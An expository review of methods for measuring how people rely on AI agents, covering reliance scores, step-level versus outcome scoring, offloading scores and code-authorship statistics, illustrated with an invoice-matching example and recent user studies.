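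Some of the agent's work has a known right answer. For example, a delivery note can show whether ten chairs arrived or twelve. But there is no known right answer for how long to hold back a disputed payment or how firmly to word the email to the supplier. The right answer to a later step can also depend on an earlier mistake. If the agent matches an invoice to the wrong order and then schedules the payment that order calls for, the scheduling is correct given the match, but the payment is wrong. Whoever scores the month's work must decide whether to count that as one error or two.

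Lastly, participants in an experiment have to enter a final answer for every question, so the record shows whether they kept or changed their first one. In the invoice workflow, scheduled payments go out unless the worker stops them, so she can accept 300 of them by doing nothing. She can also reject the agent's work in ways that the agent's logs don't record, such as phoning a supplier to sort out a bill herself.

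### Three ways to repair the measures

Researchers have applied these measures to multi-step fact-checking in a study described later. There are three possible ways to repair the measures for work that people hand over entirely.

The most direct way to find out what users would have answered on their own is to ask them first. In the invoice workflow, the worker would then have to do the job she is handing over. Answering first would also change her behaviour. He et al. cite earlier work by Zana Buçinca's team, which used an initial answer as a "cognitive forcing" technique to make people think before they accept advice. Together, the three such techniques the team tested reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did. A researcher who asks for a first answer is therefore using a technique meant to reduce the same over-reliance that the experiment is meant to measure.

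Bo and colleagues chose the two-stage design partly for this effect. Their participants were online workers with no stake in the questions, and the team feared that showing the advice immediately would produce "artificially high over-reliance rates". That worry is reasonable if the experiment is meant to represent a student who tries a problem before consulting a chatbot. But the invoice worker starts with the agent's output, so the higher rate may be realistic for her.

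Asking people for a first answer might also distort reliance, because they may be reluctant to abandon what they have just written. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants knew that the AI had been right about 76% of the time, but after seeing its answers they were right only 49.8% of the time. This was still well above their accuracy alone. Attachment to their first answers could explain some of the gap between their accuracy and the AI's, but so could distrust of the AI.

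It would be quicker to ask the worker for a plan before the agent starts. She could write down how she would settle mismatches, for example by paying only for what the delivery note confirms, and a researcher could then compare the agent's decisions with her rule. This takes minutes, but it covers only the situations she thought of and gives no first answer for the individual matches. It also changes the delegation, because she would probably give the written rule to the agent, leaving fewer disagreements to measure.

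The second fix keeps the user's task unchanged and replaces the missing first answers with those of a control group that does the same work without AI. *Misplaced Trust* reports that people follow wrong recommendations even on tasks they would otherwise get right, a finding that requires some measure of unaided performance. A control group can show the average effect of an agent's advice, but not which individuals changed their minds, which researchers need to know to calculate RSR.

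For example, suppose an agent gives wrong advice on a set of yes-or-no disputes. People working alone get 70% of them right, and a similar group with the advice gets 45% right, so the advice clearly did harm. If everyone who would have been wrong alone stayed wrong, all 45 points come from the 70, and RSR is 45/70, or 0.64. If they all somehow ended up right instead, they account for 30 of the 45 points, only 15 come from the 70, and RSR is 15/70, or 0.21. The second case is far-fetched, because people would have to drop a wrong answer just after the agent had confirmed it. RSR is probably near 0.64, but the two averages aren't enough to establish that.

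The control group also has to do all the work that the other group delegates. For later steps, its members would need to start with the agent's matches, or they would be settling different mismatches from the other group. The result describes a group, but the worker's employer wants to know about her individually.

A third option is to count only contested steps, meaning those where the user challenged or changed what the agent did. This needs only ordinary logs and resembles how Schemmer and colleagues drop cases of initial agreement. But in delegated work the user finds a disagreement only by checking, whereas a two-stage experiment reveals every disagreement before the person decides how to respond.

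Suppose the agent settles 40 mismatches and gets 9 wrong. The worker opens 10 of the 40, objects to 4 that are wrong, and corrects them. She never looks at the other 5 errors. If only contested steps count, her RSR is a perfect 4 out of 4, even though 5 wrong payments went out. The calculation omits the errors she never checked, which are the steps where she relied on the agent too much.

Even a complete list of disagreements might be too short to use. If the worker handles 300 invoices a month and the agent mismatches 2 in 1,000, it will make about 0.6 errors a month, nearly all of which she would have avoided. User A's RSR is calculated from 15 such cases. Collecting that many would take around two years, and by then the worker's company would probably have replaced the agent.

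An auditor can avoid the selection problem by fixing the list of steps before seeing what the worker did, for instance by including all 40 mismatches. The auditor would then find that the worker stopped 4 of the 9 faulty settlements, which is her catch rate, and none of the 31 sound ones, which is her false alarm rate. Neither rate requires her to have had a first answer.

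## Measuring reliance at the plan, at each step and at the outcome

An auditor calculating the invoice worker's catch rate has to decide whether to score her approval of the plan, of each step or of the finished payment file. The choice can change the result, because the agent can make a wrong payment by carrying out one step of a sound plan badly, or arrive at the right payment from a flawed plan.

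Gaole He of Delft University of Technology led two experiments that examined the stages before the final answer. Both used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model long since surpassed, so the AI's success rates are a poor guide to how today's agents perform. The problems with scoring people would be the same with a better model.

### Judging the parts of a claim

In *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance*, He, Hemmer and colleagues (2025) had 233 people check ten factual claims with an AI's help. The AI split each claim into three sub-claims, retrieved Wikipedia passages for each, judged each sub-claim true or false, and combined the results into a final answer. For example, it split a claim about a trade agreement into whether the agreement is a treaty, whether its purpose is to extend the trading system to services, and whether every World Trade Organization member is a party to it. The researchers picked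 the claims so that the AI was right on seven of the ten, close to its 67.7% accuracy on a larger set.

Everyone answered before and after seeing the AI's final answer, and everyone had the same passages to read. The four groups differed in other ways:

- The *answer only* group judged each claim as a whole and then saw the AI's final answer.
- The *steps shown* group also judged each claim as a whole, but then saw the AI's sub-claims and its answer to each, along with the final answer.
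- The *steps worked* group judged the three sub-claims themselves before seeing any of the AI's answers.
- The *steps and passages* group did the same and also rated how useful each passage was.

| Group | Final accuracy | Agreement fraction | Switch fraction | RAIR | RSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Steps shown | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
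| Steps worked | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| Steps and passages | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.46 |

Across all groups, people's final answers agreed with the AI 78% of the time. When they initially disagreed with it, they switched to its answer 50% of the time. They were right 66% of the time, slightly less often than the AI. The groups differed reliably in accuracy, agreement and how often people kept a correct answer against wrong advice (RSR), but not in how often they switched overall or switched to correct advice (RAIR).

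Working through the steps made people agree with the AI less but did not make them more accurate. He and colleagues conclude that showing people the AI's steps encourages over-reliance, and that having them work through the steps first counteracts this but risks under-reliance. The RSR values fit this conclusion, falling from 0.73 to 0.47 when people see the steps and reaching 0.65 when they work through them.

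The results for individual claims give little support to their further conclusion that working through the steps helps when the AI's advice is misleading. On the three claims the AI got wrong, the steps-worked and answer-only groups were both right 34% of the time on average. The steps-worked group did better on one of these claims (26% against 9%) and worse on another (15% against 33%). On the seven claims the AI got right, it was right 80% of the time, against 86% for the answer-only group. On average, working through the steps helped with the misleading claims only in comparison with the steps-shown group, which was right on 24% of them.

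RSR is again based on very few cases, at most three per person. The standard deviations in the four groups range from 0.43 to 0.48, close to the maximum possible for a score between 0 and 1, so most people scored near 0 or 1.

For the two groups that judged sub-claims, the researchers calculated a score they call appropriate reliance at intermediate steps. It is the share of a claim's three sub-claims that a person judged correctly, averaged over the ten claims. The two groups averaged 0.73. But people made these judgments before they saw the AI's answers, so the score measures how well they could judge a sub-claim from the passages the AI had found. Someone could judge all thirty sub-claims correctly, adopt the AI's final answer every time, and still score 1. To measure reliance on the AI at each step, researchers would need to ask people for a second answer to each sub-claim after showing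 them the AI's, then calculate a separate RAIR and RSR for the steps.

He and colleagues tested whether good step judgments predict appropriate reliance on the final answer. They divided the people who had judged sub-claims into a better half and a worse half. The better half were more willing to accept correct advice (RAIR of 0.59 against 0.41) and more accurate overall (0.70 against 0.58), but they were no better at resisting wrong advice (RSR of 0.56 against 0.55). The researchers count their hypothesis as supported, which is generous because resisting wrong advice was half of what they meant by appropriate reliance. The better half may also have done better because they were more careful people. Even they were no more accurate than the answer-only group, which was not sorted by ability and never saw the steps.

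Rating the passages was meant to make people think harder about each step. It raised their mental workload and lowered their accuracy.

The sub-claims were largely independent of one another, which the researchers say gives a limited view of multi-step work. For example, a wrong answer about whether an agreement is a treaty does not change the question of who signed it, whereas a wrong match in the invoice workflow changes which payment appears correct.

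### Trusting the plan and trusting the execution

In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an agent for six simulated everyday tasks whose steps depended on one another: exchanging currency, paying off a credit card, booking a television repair, setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan. The agent wrote a plan and then turned each main step into one action. Three of its original plans were correct and three were flawed.

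The researchers varied whether people took part in planning and whether they took part in execution, which gave four groups. People involved in planning could add, delete, rewrite or split steps. People involved in execution could approve, comment on or replace each action before it ran.

At each stage, participants said yes or no to whether they trusted the plan, or the execution, to produce a correct outcome. The researchers rated every plan from 1 to 5 and checked every result, and then scored each answer as follows:

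- **Calibrated trust in the plan** is 1 if the user says yes and the plan is rated 5, or says no and the plan is rated below 5. Otherwise it is 0.
- **Calibrated trust in the execution** is 1 if the user says yes and the result is correct, or says no and the result is wrong. Otherwise it is 0.

If the invoice worker says she trusts a plan that leaves out checking the delivery notes, and the researchers rate that plan 4, she scores 0 for the plan. If the payments are still correct and she says she trusts the execution, she scores 1 for the execution.

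| User involved in | Calibrated trust in the plan | Calibrated trust in the execution | Correct results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Execution only | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Planning only | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Both stages | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.56 |

(The figures for trust in the execution leave out cases in which a user's edits had made the plan worse.)

Taking part made no difference to how well people's trust was calibrated at either stage. The plan scores are also worse than they look, because three plans were correct and three were flawed, so a person who trusts every plan scores 0.50. People came close to doing that. Calibrated trust ranged from 0.75 to 0.97 on the three tasks with correct plans, and from 0.03 to 0.27 on the three with flawed plans. In one group, 97% of people trusted the flawed plan for the television repair.

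He and colleagues suggest that the flawed plans were convincing because they were neatly structured and covered most of what the user had asked for. One participant wrote, "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement." The experiment didn't test this explanation, and some flaws would have been hard to recognise however the plan looked. For example, the currency plan put two transactions under one main step, but the agent carried out only one action per main step, so it bought the euros and never sold the dollars. A tutorial had explained this rule, but the plan would have seemed complete to anyone who had forgotten it.

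Involvement improved some of the work and made some of it worse. People who could edit the plans slightly improved the currency plan, from a rating of 2.0 to about 2.4, but they made all three correct plans worse. Involvement in execution helped most with the trip to Japan, where the agent tended to pick an itinerary that didn't fit the request. The share of correct results rose from 3–6% to 22–23%.

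Both formulas score what people say, so they measure trust rather than reliance. People in the fully automatic group could say they distrusted a plan but could do nothing about it, and people in the other groups could distrust a plan and run it anyway. The study also recorded behaviour, and 104 of the 121 people who could edit plans changed at least one. It could have measured reliance by using those records to check whether each person changed the flawed plans and left the correct ones alone.

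Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) came closer to this in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. They asked 214 people to review an AI's plans for writing tasks and the drafts it wrote from them. Three of the five plans contained a deliberate flaw. The researchers read each person's written feedback and counted accepting flawed work as over-reliance and rejecting sound work as under-reliance. However, every draft followed its plan exactly, so a flawed plan always led to a flawed draft, and one judgment could cover both the plan and the draft.

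### When the plan and the result disagree

Outside such a design, judging trust by the plan and judging it by the result can lead to opposite conclusions. In the fully automatic group of *Plan-Then-Execute*, 79% of people trusted the credit-card plan. They scored 0 because the researchers rated the plan as flawed for lacking a step to look up the full card number. Yet the agent completed the task correctly 78% of the time. For the trip to Japan, 81% trusted the plan and scored 1 because the plan was correct, but only 6% of the results were correct.

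People judged whether carrying out the plan would produce a correct outcome. Most who said yes to the credit-card plan were right, and most who said yes to the trip plan were wrong. Scoring their answers against the quality of the plan instead reversed both results.

Plan ratings predicted results well only at the bottom of the scale. Plans rated 1 or 2 led to a correct result 1.8% of the time, compared with 59% for plans rated 3 or 4 and 66.7% for plans rated a perfect 5. When a plan rated 5 failed, it was usually because the agent chose an invalid action or got a detail of an action wrong.

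*A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap when people carried out the plans themselves. The researchers had 126 people answer maths and trivia questions by following plans written by language models, and collected 4,388 attempts. People's preference between two plans predicted which one would help more barely better than chance. The researchers also examined 100 failed attempts and found that the cause was often a valid step that a person or a model had carried out badly.

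A plan is still worth reviewing, but how much review it needs depends on what the user checks later. One developer interviewed for *Waypoint* (2026) spent less than five minutes on a plan and then inspected the resulting code line by line. Another barely looked at the code, having already read the plan. Each would look careless if reliance were measured only at the stage they reviewed lightly. Whether either relied too much on the agent depends on how faithfully it followed the plan and which errors each developer could still catch.

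A single score for the whole session hides such differences. Ma and colleagues separately noted what people did while planning, implementing, reviewing and delivering the work, but their involvement scale gave each session one number from 1 to 5. Someone who planned closely and reviewed carelessly could get the same number as someone who did the opposite.

Looking at an agent's steps can make people worse at judging the result. In an exploratory study by Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 12 people judged whether an agent had answered questions correctly. They recognized wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% of the time with a checklist of the answer's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The sample is tiny and each display came with different questions, so the size of the gap means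 little. The participants' explanations are more informative. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the process had seemed reasonable, which shows how someone can approve a series of sensible-looking steps and miss that the answer is wrong.

### One wrong match and five approvals

Suppose a supplier bills the invoice worker's company £1,200 for twelve chairs. The company had ordered ten, for £1,000, and ten arrived. The agent collects the invoice correctly but matches it to an older order for twelve chairs. It then compares the invoice with that order, finds no mismatch, schedules a payment of £1,200 and tells the supplier to expect it. The worker approves all five steps.

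Only the second step introduces an error. Given the match, the agent was right to find no discrepancy, schedule £1,200 and send the email it did. Four of her five approvals therefore look appropriate, yet the company overpaid by £200.

Suppose a colleague also approves the first three steps but finds the payment odd, stops it and finishes the job herself. She has judged four of the agent's steps and saved the company £200. The usual ways of combining steps into a score rate the two women very differently.

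| Scoring rule | Worker (approves all five) | Colleague (stops the payment) |
|---|---|---|
| Each step given its inputs | 4/5 = 0.80 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| Each step given the true facts | 1/5 = 0.20 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| First error only | missed | missed |
| Steps weighted by consequence, given their inputs | 9/10 = 0.90 | 3/9 = 0.33 |
| Outcome alone | wrong | right |

**Scoring each step given its inputs** ranks the worker above her colleague, because the payment was correct given the match and refusing it counts as a false alarm. Longer workflows also raise the score. If the agent had taken ten steps and only one contained a new error, the worker would have scored 0.90 for the same oversight. She also gets credit for approvals that involved no judgment. One person interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* described long sessions with an AI in which their replies were mostly "yes", "no" or a request to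 fix something.

The rule is still useful for finding which step went wrong, and it avoids blaming the worker four times for one bad match. But what she could see also matters. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave people requests to review, such as one to email a file to an approved auditor. The request looked harmless, but an earlier step had filled the file with invoice details that the user had said not to send. People who saw only a short description of the pending action approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests, compared with 32.5% for people who also saw the original instructions and a log of the earlier steps. If the worker's screen shows only the payment and the order it matches, approving the payment may be reasonable given how little the screen tells her.

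**Scoring each step given the true facts** puts the colleague ahead, but it counts one mistake as four. Researchers who build tests of AI reasoning disagree about whether to score steps this way. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test of whether AI systems can find errors in mathematical proofs, requires human graders to mark a step wrong if it builds on a wrong step, even when its own logic is right. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about sound recordings, is more lenient. A later step that only restates an error can still count as correct, but a step that uses the error to reach a further conclusion is wrong and usually takes the original error's label. Under that convention, the agent's last three steps would probably all count as errors with the same label as the first.

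**Scoring only the first error** avoids having to decide how to score later steps. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) does this with AI reasoning, discarding every step after the first wrong one on the grounds that the correctness of those steps is undefined. That is sensible for testing whether a program can find where an argument goes wrong. But as a measure of reliance, it would miss the most important difference between the two women, which is that the colleague caught the error in time and the worker did not. It would also miss a new, unrelated error in the email.

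The first error may not be the one that matters, either. The agent might collect the same invoice twice and then drop the duplicate. Researchers studying why agents fail therefore look for a *decisive* error. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines this as the earliest step whose correction would have made the task succeed. *DeFA* (2026), a method for finding such steps, gives an example in which an agent retrieves a table of film rankings at step 12, uses it to compare two rankings at step 16 and reports the result at step 19. The method identifies step 16 as the decisive error, although the chain begins at step 12 and the wrong answer appears at step 19. Finding a decisive error requires working out what would have happened if that step had been correct. This is easy in the chairs example but hard in a workflow where the agent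 would have chosen its later steps differently.

**Weighting steps by consequence** is meant to stop trivial approvals from outweighing serious ones. The table gives the payment a weight of 5, resolving mismatches 2, and the other steps 1 each. This raises the worker's score to 0.90, because the heaviest step was correct given its inputs. If the auditor keeps the same weights but judges the steps by the true facts, her score falls to 0.10 and her colleague's rises from 0.33 to 0.67. The weights magnify the effect of the auditor's decision about how to treat inherited errors. The choice of weights is also open to argument. An auditor could give matching a weight of 5 and the payment 1, arguing that a bad match spoils everything after it. The worker would then score 0.50 even with each step judged by its inputs.

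Any weighted average also lets enough good approvals make up for a disastrous one. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), another test built on mathematical proofs, avoids this by separating fatal errors from recoverable ones. A single fatal error invalidates a proof, while a recoverable error doesn't necessarily. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) is stricter and multiplies the step scores instead of averaging them. The agent's work on the chairs would score 1 × 0 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 0, and no number of correct steps could raise that. But multiplication also gives 0 for a harmless slip, such as the duplicate invoice.

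**Scoring the outcome alone** gives the right result in the chairs example, and the company's accountant would choose it. But it doesn't show where the error began or how carefully the worker looked for it. Like any outcome standard, it also rewards luck, as when people trusted the flawed credit-card plan and the task still succeeded.

For the chairs, the most informative record would combine two of these rules by noting the step at which the error began and the step, if any, at which the user stopped it. The worker's record would read "began at step 2, never stopped", and her colleague's would read "began at step 2, stopped at step 4, before any money moved". An auditor could then count the errors that did harm and still see how many chances the user had to catch them.

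### Why five approvals are not five observations

Scoring each step gives researchers more data than scoring only outcomes. If 40 workers each approve every step of a five-step workflow, a study has 200 approvals to analyse instead of 40 outcomes. But the approvals within a workflow are related. A worker who doesn't open the list of matches probably won't open the payment file either, and a wrong match makes the later steps wrong too, at least when they are judged against the true facts.

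A standard formula from survey statistics gives the effective number of observations as the total divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of observations per person and *r* is the correlation between them. If 200 approvals come from 40 workers, five from each, and the correlation between one worker's approvals is 0.5, they count as about 67 independent approvals. If every worker either approves everything or refuses everything, the correlation is 1 and the 200 are equivalent to 40.

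Hossain and colleagues collected 960 decisions from 80 people and warn that treating the decisions as independent would overstate the precision of the results. They used a statistical model that accounts for differences in approval rates between people and between scenarios. They estimated that an interface explaining the combined effect of an agent's steps lowered unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with a plain log of the same facts. The plausible range was from a fall of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8, so the interface may have made no difference.

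A simpler remedy is to average each person's scores before comparing groups. *From Review to Reuse* (2026), a study of how people review an agent's finished work, did this for measures such as how many of the agent's steps people could recall. It kept sessions separate for yes-or-no results, because each person had only one or two sessions in each condition and averages would have been very coarse.

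Averaging removes the false precision but hides how errors cluster. In the fact-checking experiment, people judged 73% of sub-claims correctly. With that average, they would have judged all three parts of a claim correctly 39% of the time if their errors were independent (0.73 × 0.73 × 0.73), 73% if they got each claim's parts either all right or all wrong, and 19% if their errors were spread across as many claims as possible. A company that needs whole invoices to be right would have to count the invoices with no errors.

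## Measuring how much of the work was handed over

Scoring approvals shows how well people judged an agent's work, but not how much work they handed over. Suppose two programmers write similar programs with an AI's help. The first divides the job into parts, asks for help with some of them and tests each one. The second pastes in the whole assignment and submits what comes back. Both accept the AI's output, but the first does much more of the thinking.

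Padmakumar and colleagues designed the *offloading score* to capture this difference. It estimates the fraction of a job's steps that an AI saved the user. A high score means heavy reliance, which may or may not be appropriate.

### Counting the steps an AI saves

The calculation starts with a recording of the user's clicks, keystrokes and screen. Software cuts the recording wherever the screen changes noticeably. A language model then describes each piece and groups the pieces into a workflow of *n* steps, such as writing a prompt or testing a page.

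Next, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 identifies the steps in which the user worked with an AI. For each one, it writes the steps an average person would have needed to reach the same point without AI. Replacing the AI-assisted steps with these gives a hypothetical workflow of *m* steps, and the offloading score is (*m* − *n*)/*m*.

For example, suppose a session has 12 steps, 3 of them AI-assisted, and an average person would have needed 15 steps to do what those 3 achieved. The other 9 steps are unchanged, so *m* is 9 + 15 = 24 and the score is (24 − 12)/24 = 0.5, which means the AI saved half the steps.

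In one real session, a programmer adapting a game for phones accepted a batch of layout changes from an AI. The model replaced this one step with nine, including finding the right files, editing the layout and testing it at several screen widths.

### Forty developers with one hour or four

Nobody knows a person's true level of reliance, so the researchers tested the score indirectly, using time pressure. Earlier studies had found that people rely more on tools when they are rushed. The researchers hired 40 freelance developers to build small web applications, such as a work timer or a recipe finder, with any AI tools they liked. Half had one hour and half had four. If the score is a valid measure of reliance, it should be higher for the one-hour group.

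| Measure | One hour | Four hours | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offloading score | 0.451 | 0.308 | 0.018 |
| Share of final code attributed to AI | 0.152 | 0.052 | 0.072 |
| Self-reported mental load (out of 7) | 3.63 | 3.56 | 0.881 |
| Share of steps that were AI-assisted | 16.40% | 9.68% | 0.03 |

The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the time limit had no effect, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. The difference in offloading scores met this threshold, but the differences in the share of AI code and in self-reported load did not. The share of AI code was nearly three times as high in the one-hour group, but it varied a lot from person to person. It was also hard to measure, because the researchers had to infer whether the person or the AI wrote each line from pastes, keystrokes and descriptions of the session.

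The share of AI-assisted steps, in the last row of the table, also separates the two groups, and measuring it doesn't require anyone to imagine how the work would have gone without AI. Padmakumar and colleagues report this share to describe the sessions, not as an alternative measure, but it makes it unclear how much the imagined workflow adds.

The two measures are closely related. If a share *p* of the steps are AI-assisted, and each would have taken *k* steps by hand, the offloading score is *p*(*k* − 1)/(1 + *p*(*k* − 1)). Putting the group averages into this formula gives a *k* of about 6.0 for the one-hour group and 5.6 for the four-hour group. These values are rough, because the formula doesn't hold exactly for averages, but they suggest that each AI-assisted step saved about as much work in both groups, and that the gap in offloading scores comes almost entirely from the difference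 in the share of steps that were AI-assisted.

The rushed developers, who had one hour, used AI about as often as those who had four. Both groups averaged 17 or 18 AI-assisted steps, but the one-hour group took 132 steps without AI and the four-hour group took 157. But the one-hour group reused the AI's output directly in 25.6% of interactions, compared with 11.9% for the four-hour group, and rejected it less often (15.6% against 22.8%).

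Offloading scores also had almost no correlation (−0.07) with how much participants said they trusted their AI tools, perhaps because 35 of the 40 rated their trust at 4 or 5 out of 5.

### The same score for good and bad delegation

Two people can hand over the same amount of work and have very different reasons to worry. Suppose the invoice worker and a colleague each have 300 invoices to match and 40 mismatches to settle. Each half of the job takes 200 steps by hand or one step to hand over. The worker gives the agent the matching and settles the mismatches herself, while her colleague does the opposite. Both take 201 steps where an average person would take 400, so their offloading scores are both about 0.50.

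As before, the agent matches 2 invoices in 1,000 incorrectly, while either woman would match 20 incorrectly. The agent gets 9 of the 40 mismatches wrong, and we assume either woman would get 2 wrong. The worker, who handed over the matching, can then expect 0.6 + 2 = 2.6 errors, and her colleague, who handed over the mismatches, can expect 6 + 9 = 15. To tell which of them delegated well, an auditor needs to know which parts they handed over and how reliable the agent is at each.

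In line with the goal standard, Padmakumar and colleagues tested what users understood. After the task, each participant answered ten questions about their own program, such as how it stored a user's history. A language model compared the answers with the code and scored each answer 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1. To illustrate the method, the researchers treated an average score of 0.33 as good enough.

Higher offloading was weakly correlated with poorer understanding (−0.145), a result that could easily arise by chance among 40 people. The researchers then set aside 11 participants who had moderate to high offloading scores but still understood their programs well. Among the rest, the correlation was −0.440. They used this relationship to set a threshold at the offloading score above which people's understanding generally fell below 0.33. They propose using the threshold to flag over-reliance in new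 users who haven't taken the test.

The 11 participants the researchers set aside are a problem for the threshold. One of them had an offloading score of 0.65, the highest in the group, but understood the program well enough. Five said they had used AI to build features they didn't know how to build themselves. One spoke of "not wanting to limit themselves to one line of thinking" and had planned the work in a long exchange with the AI. The researchers conclude that heavy reliance can be appropriate when people use AI to learn.

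That is plausible, but the group was set apart partly by its good understanding, which the threshold is supposed to predict. Removing people who don't fit a trend also makes the trend look stronger. If a new user scores 0.6, we can't tell from the score alone whether they belong with the learners or with those who lost track of their own program. We would still have to test their understanding, though the threshold might help us decide whom to test.

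Follow-up interviews suggest reasons for the other scores, although the researchers spoke to only two people from each group. Interviewees with high scores and poor understanding sometimes didn't know that the AI had added certain features. Both interviewees with low scores said they hadn't known how to use the tools effectively and would have used them more if they had. They may have been under-reliant, which a threshold for over-reliance cannot detect.

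### What the imagined workflow gets wrong

The score depends on a language model's lists of hypothetical replacement steps. To check these lists, the researchers asked 20 participants to rate five each from their own sessions. Participants gave more than 85% of the lists at least 3 out of 5 for being a reasonable way to reach the same point, and more than 60% a 4 or 5. But the formula uses only the number of steps, and a reasonable list can still have too many.

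An example on Padmakumar and colleagues' project website shows how this can happen. A participant asked an AI how to add a button that fetches recipes, and read its plan. The model replaced this step with seven, from reading the documentation to writing and testing the code. But the participant then wrote and tested the code themselves, so much of that work is counted twice. The website shows five steps from this session. With the seven replacement steps, *m* is 11 and the score for this stretch is 6/11, or 0.55. If the AI saved only the two steps of reading the documentation and planning, *m* is 6 and the score is 1/6, or 0.17.

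The score can also make careful users look more reliant. The model wrote its longest replacements for steps in which people questioned or debugged the AI's output. The replacements were about as long when people rejected the output as when they reused it directly. A user who rejects a bad answer and does the work by hand therefore gets a score that includes work the AI didn't save them.

The score also depends on how finely the software divides the work into steps. In the 12-step example, suppose the software divides the user's 9 unaided steps into 18, but the model still replaces the AI-assisted steps with 15. The user has done the same work, but *n* is now 21, *m* is 33 and the score falls from 0.50 to 0.36. The researchers tell the model to match the size of the surrounding steps, which should reduce such errors, but they acknowledge that step size can vary. A recording also doesn't show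 thinking, just as an agent's log doesn't show careful reading.

The replacement steps are those an average person would need, and that person may be quite unlike the user. In the 12-step job, an expert who could have done the AI's part in 6 steps would score 0.20 if the measure used their own step count, and a beginner who needed 30 steps would score 0.69. Because the measure uses the average, both get 0.50. Padmakumar and colleagues chose the average because individual estimates based on a short recording would be noisy, and because a common baseline lets them use the same method for everyone. Using the average makes sense for comparing groups, but it makes an individual's score hard to interpret.

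The study had only 40 participants, all programmers, and tested the score against only one influence on reliance. Its participants also did most of their steps without AI, unlike someone who delegates a whole workflow. If the invoice worker makes one request that saves her 600 steps and then releases the payments, her score is 599/601, or 0.997. If she also checks all 40 mismatches, one step each, her score is 599/641, or 0.93. Those checks are the most important thing she could do, but they lower her score by only about 0.06.

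### Who wrote the code

A simpler measure is how much of the finished product the AI made. Programming suits this approach because software can track each line of code. The largest record is *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), which collected almost 18,000 sessions of developers working with coding agents on public projects. The developers had installed a tool that logs each session, links it to the resulting commit (a saved set of changes to the project), and records whether the agent or the human wrote each line.

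In the September 2026 version of the data, agents wrote an average of 55.3% of the committed lines, but few sessions were close to that average. Humans wrote all the committed code in 25.0% of sessions, agents wrote at least 99% of it in 41.1% (which the researchers call "vibe coding"), and the two shared the writing in the remaining 33.9%. Vibe coding rose from under 20% of sessions in February to over 50% in recent months.

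Authorship is a poor measure of reliance at both ends of this scale. In the human-only sessions, people still used agents to explain code and find bugs. A developer who lets an agent diagnose a fault and then types the one-line fix it suggests has relied on it for nearly everything, but counts as the sole author. At the other end, a developer might specify a function in detail, have the agent write it, and then test it thoroughly. The agent counts as the sole author, although the developer made most of the decisions.

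Even the authorship labels can be wrong. In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) used a different dataset, which labels whole pull requests (sets of proposed changes to a project) as the work of an agent or a human. They inspected 325 pull requests labelled as agents' work. The agent had made all the substantive changes in 67.1% of them, an agent and a human had both contributed in 21.8%, and a human had made all the changes in 6.2%. They couldn't tell who had made the changes in the rest.

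### Why more of an agent's code survives

Baumann and colleagues also measured how much of the agents' code people kept. *Coding efficiency* is the number of agent-written lines that reach the commit, divided by all the lines the agent produced. The *code survival rate* divides the same number by the lines in the agent's final version, so the agent's rewrites of its own work don't lower it. If an agent produces 1,000 lines, replaces 100 of them, and the user commits 630 of the 900 that remain, its efficiency is 63% and its survival rate is 70%.

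| Sessions | Coding efficiency | Code survival rate |
|---|---|---|
| Shared writing | 55.9% | 62.6% |
| Vibe coding | 65.0% | 69.9% |
| Both | 59.4% | 65.4% |

These figures come from the 47.7% of sessions that the researchers could link clearly to committed lines. People chose not to commit most of the lost code.

The first release of *SWE-chat*, with 6,000 sessions, reported coding efficiency of 44%. The figure later rose to 59.4%, which may partly reflect better agents, but the sample also changed. The number of projects grew from 205 to 707, and the share of sessions using Anthropic's Claude Code fell from 85% to 68.8%.

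People kept more of the agent's code in vibe coding than when they and the agent both wrote code. Baumann and colleagues warn that this could be because the agent's code was better or because people examined it less. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 lines for each of two developers, and 200 of each developer's lines are faulty. One developer removes 150 of the faulty lines, for a survival rate of 85%. The other removes nothing, and a third developer, whose agent made no mistakes, also keeps everything, so both have a rate of 100%. The survival rate is the same for the careless developer and the one with the better agent, and it is lowest for the careful developer.

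A lower rate doesn't prove that a developer was careful, either, because the first developer would also have scored 85% by removing 150 sound lines. To interpret the rate, researchers need to know which lines were faulty. They can then calculate the catch rate, which is 75% for the first developer and 0% for the second, and the false alarm rate, which is 0% for both.

Baumann and colleagues ran an automated security scanner on the projects before and after each commit. Vibe-coded commits introduced 0.47 potential vulnerabilities per 1,000 added lines, compared with 0.15 for shared code and 0.12 for human-only code. The sessions in which people kept the most agent code were therefore also the ones whose commits introduced the most potential vulnerabilities per line, which makes it hard to attribute the higher survival rate to better code alone. This doesn't prove that people checked less,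 because the sessions may have involved different kinds of work. The scanner also covers only security, and a third of its findings came from a single rule about how projects refer to outside automation scripts.

The survival figures are probably too high for agents' work as a whole. If a developer gives up on a session and commits nothing, the log never reaches the dataset, so some of the agents' worst failures are missing. A smaller error lowers the figures, because code counted as deleted can survive in a different form. The researchers checked 100 deletions of agent-written code and found that the code in 8 of them had reappeared in the commit with changes or in a similar form.

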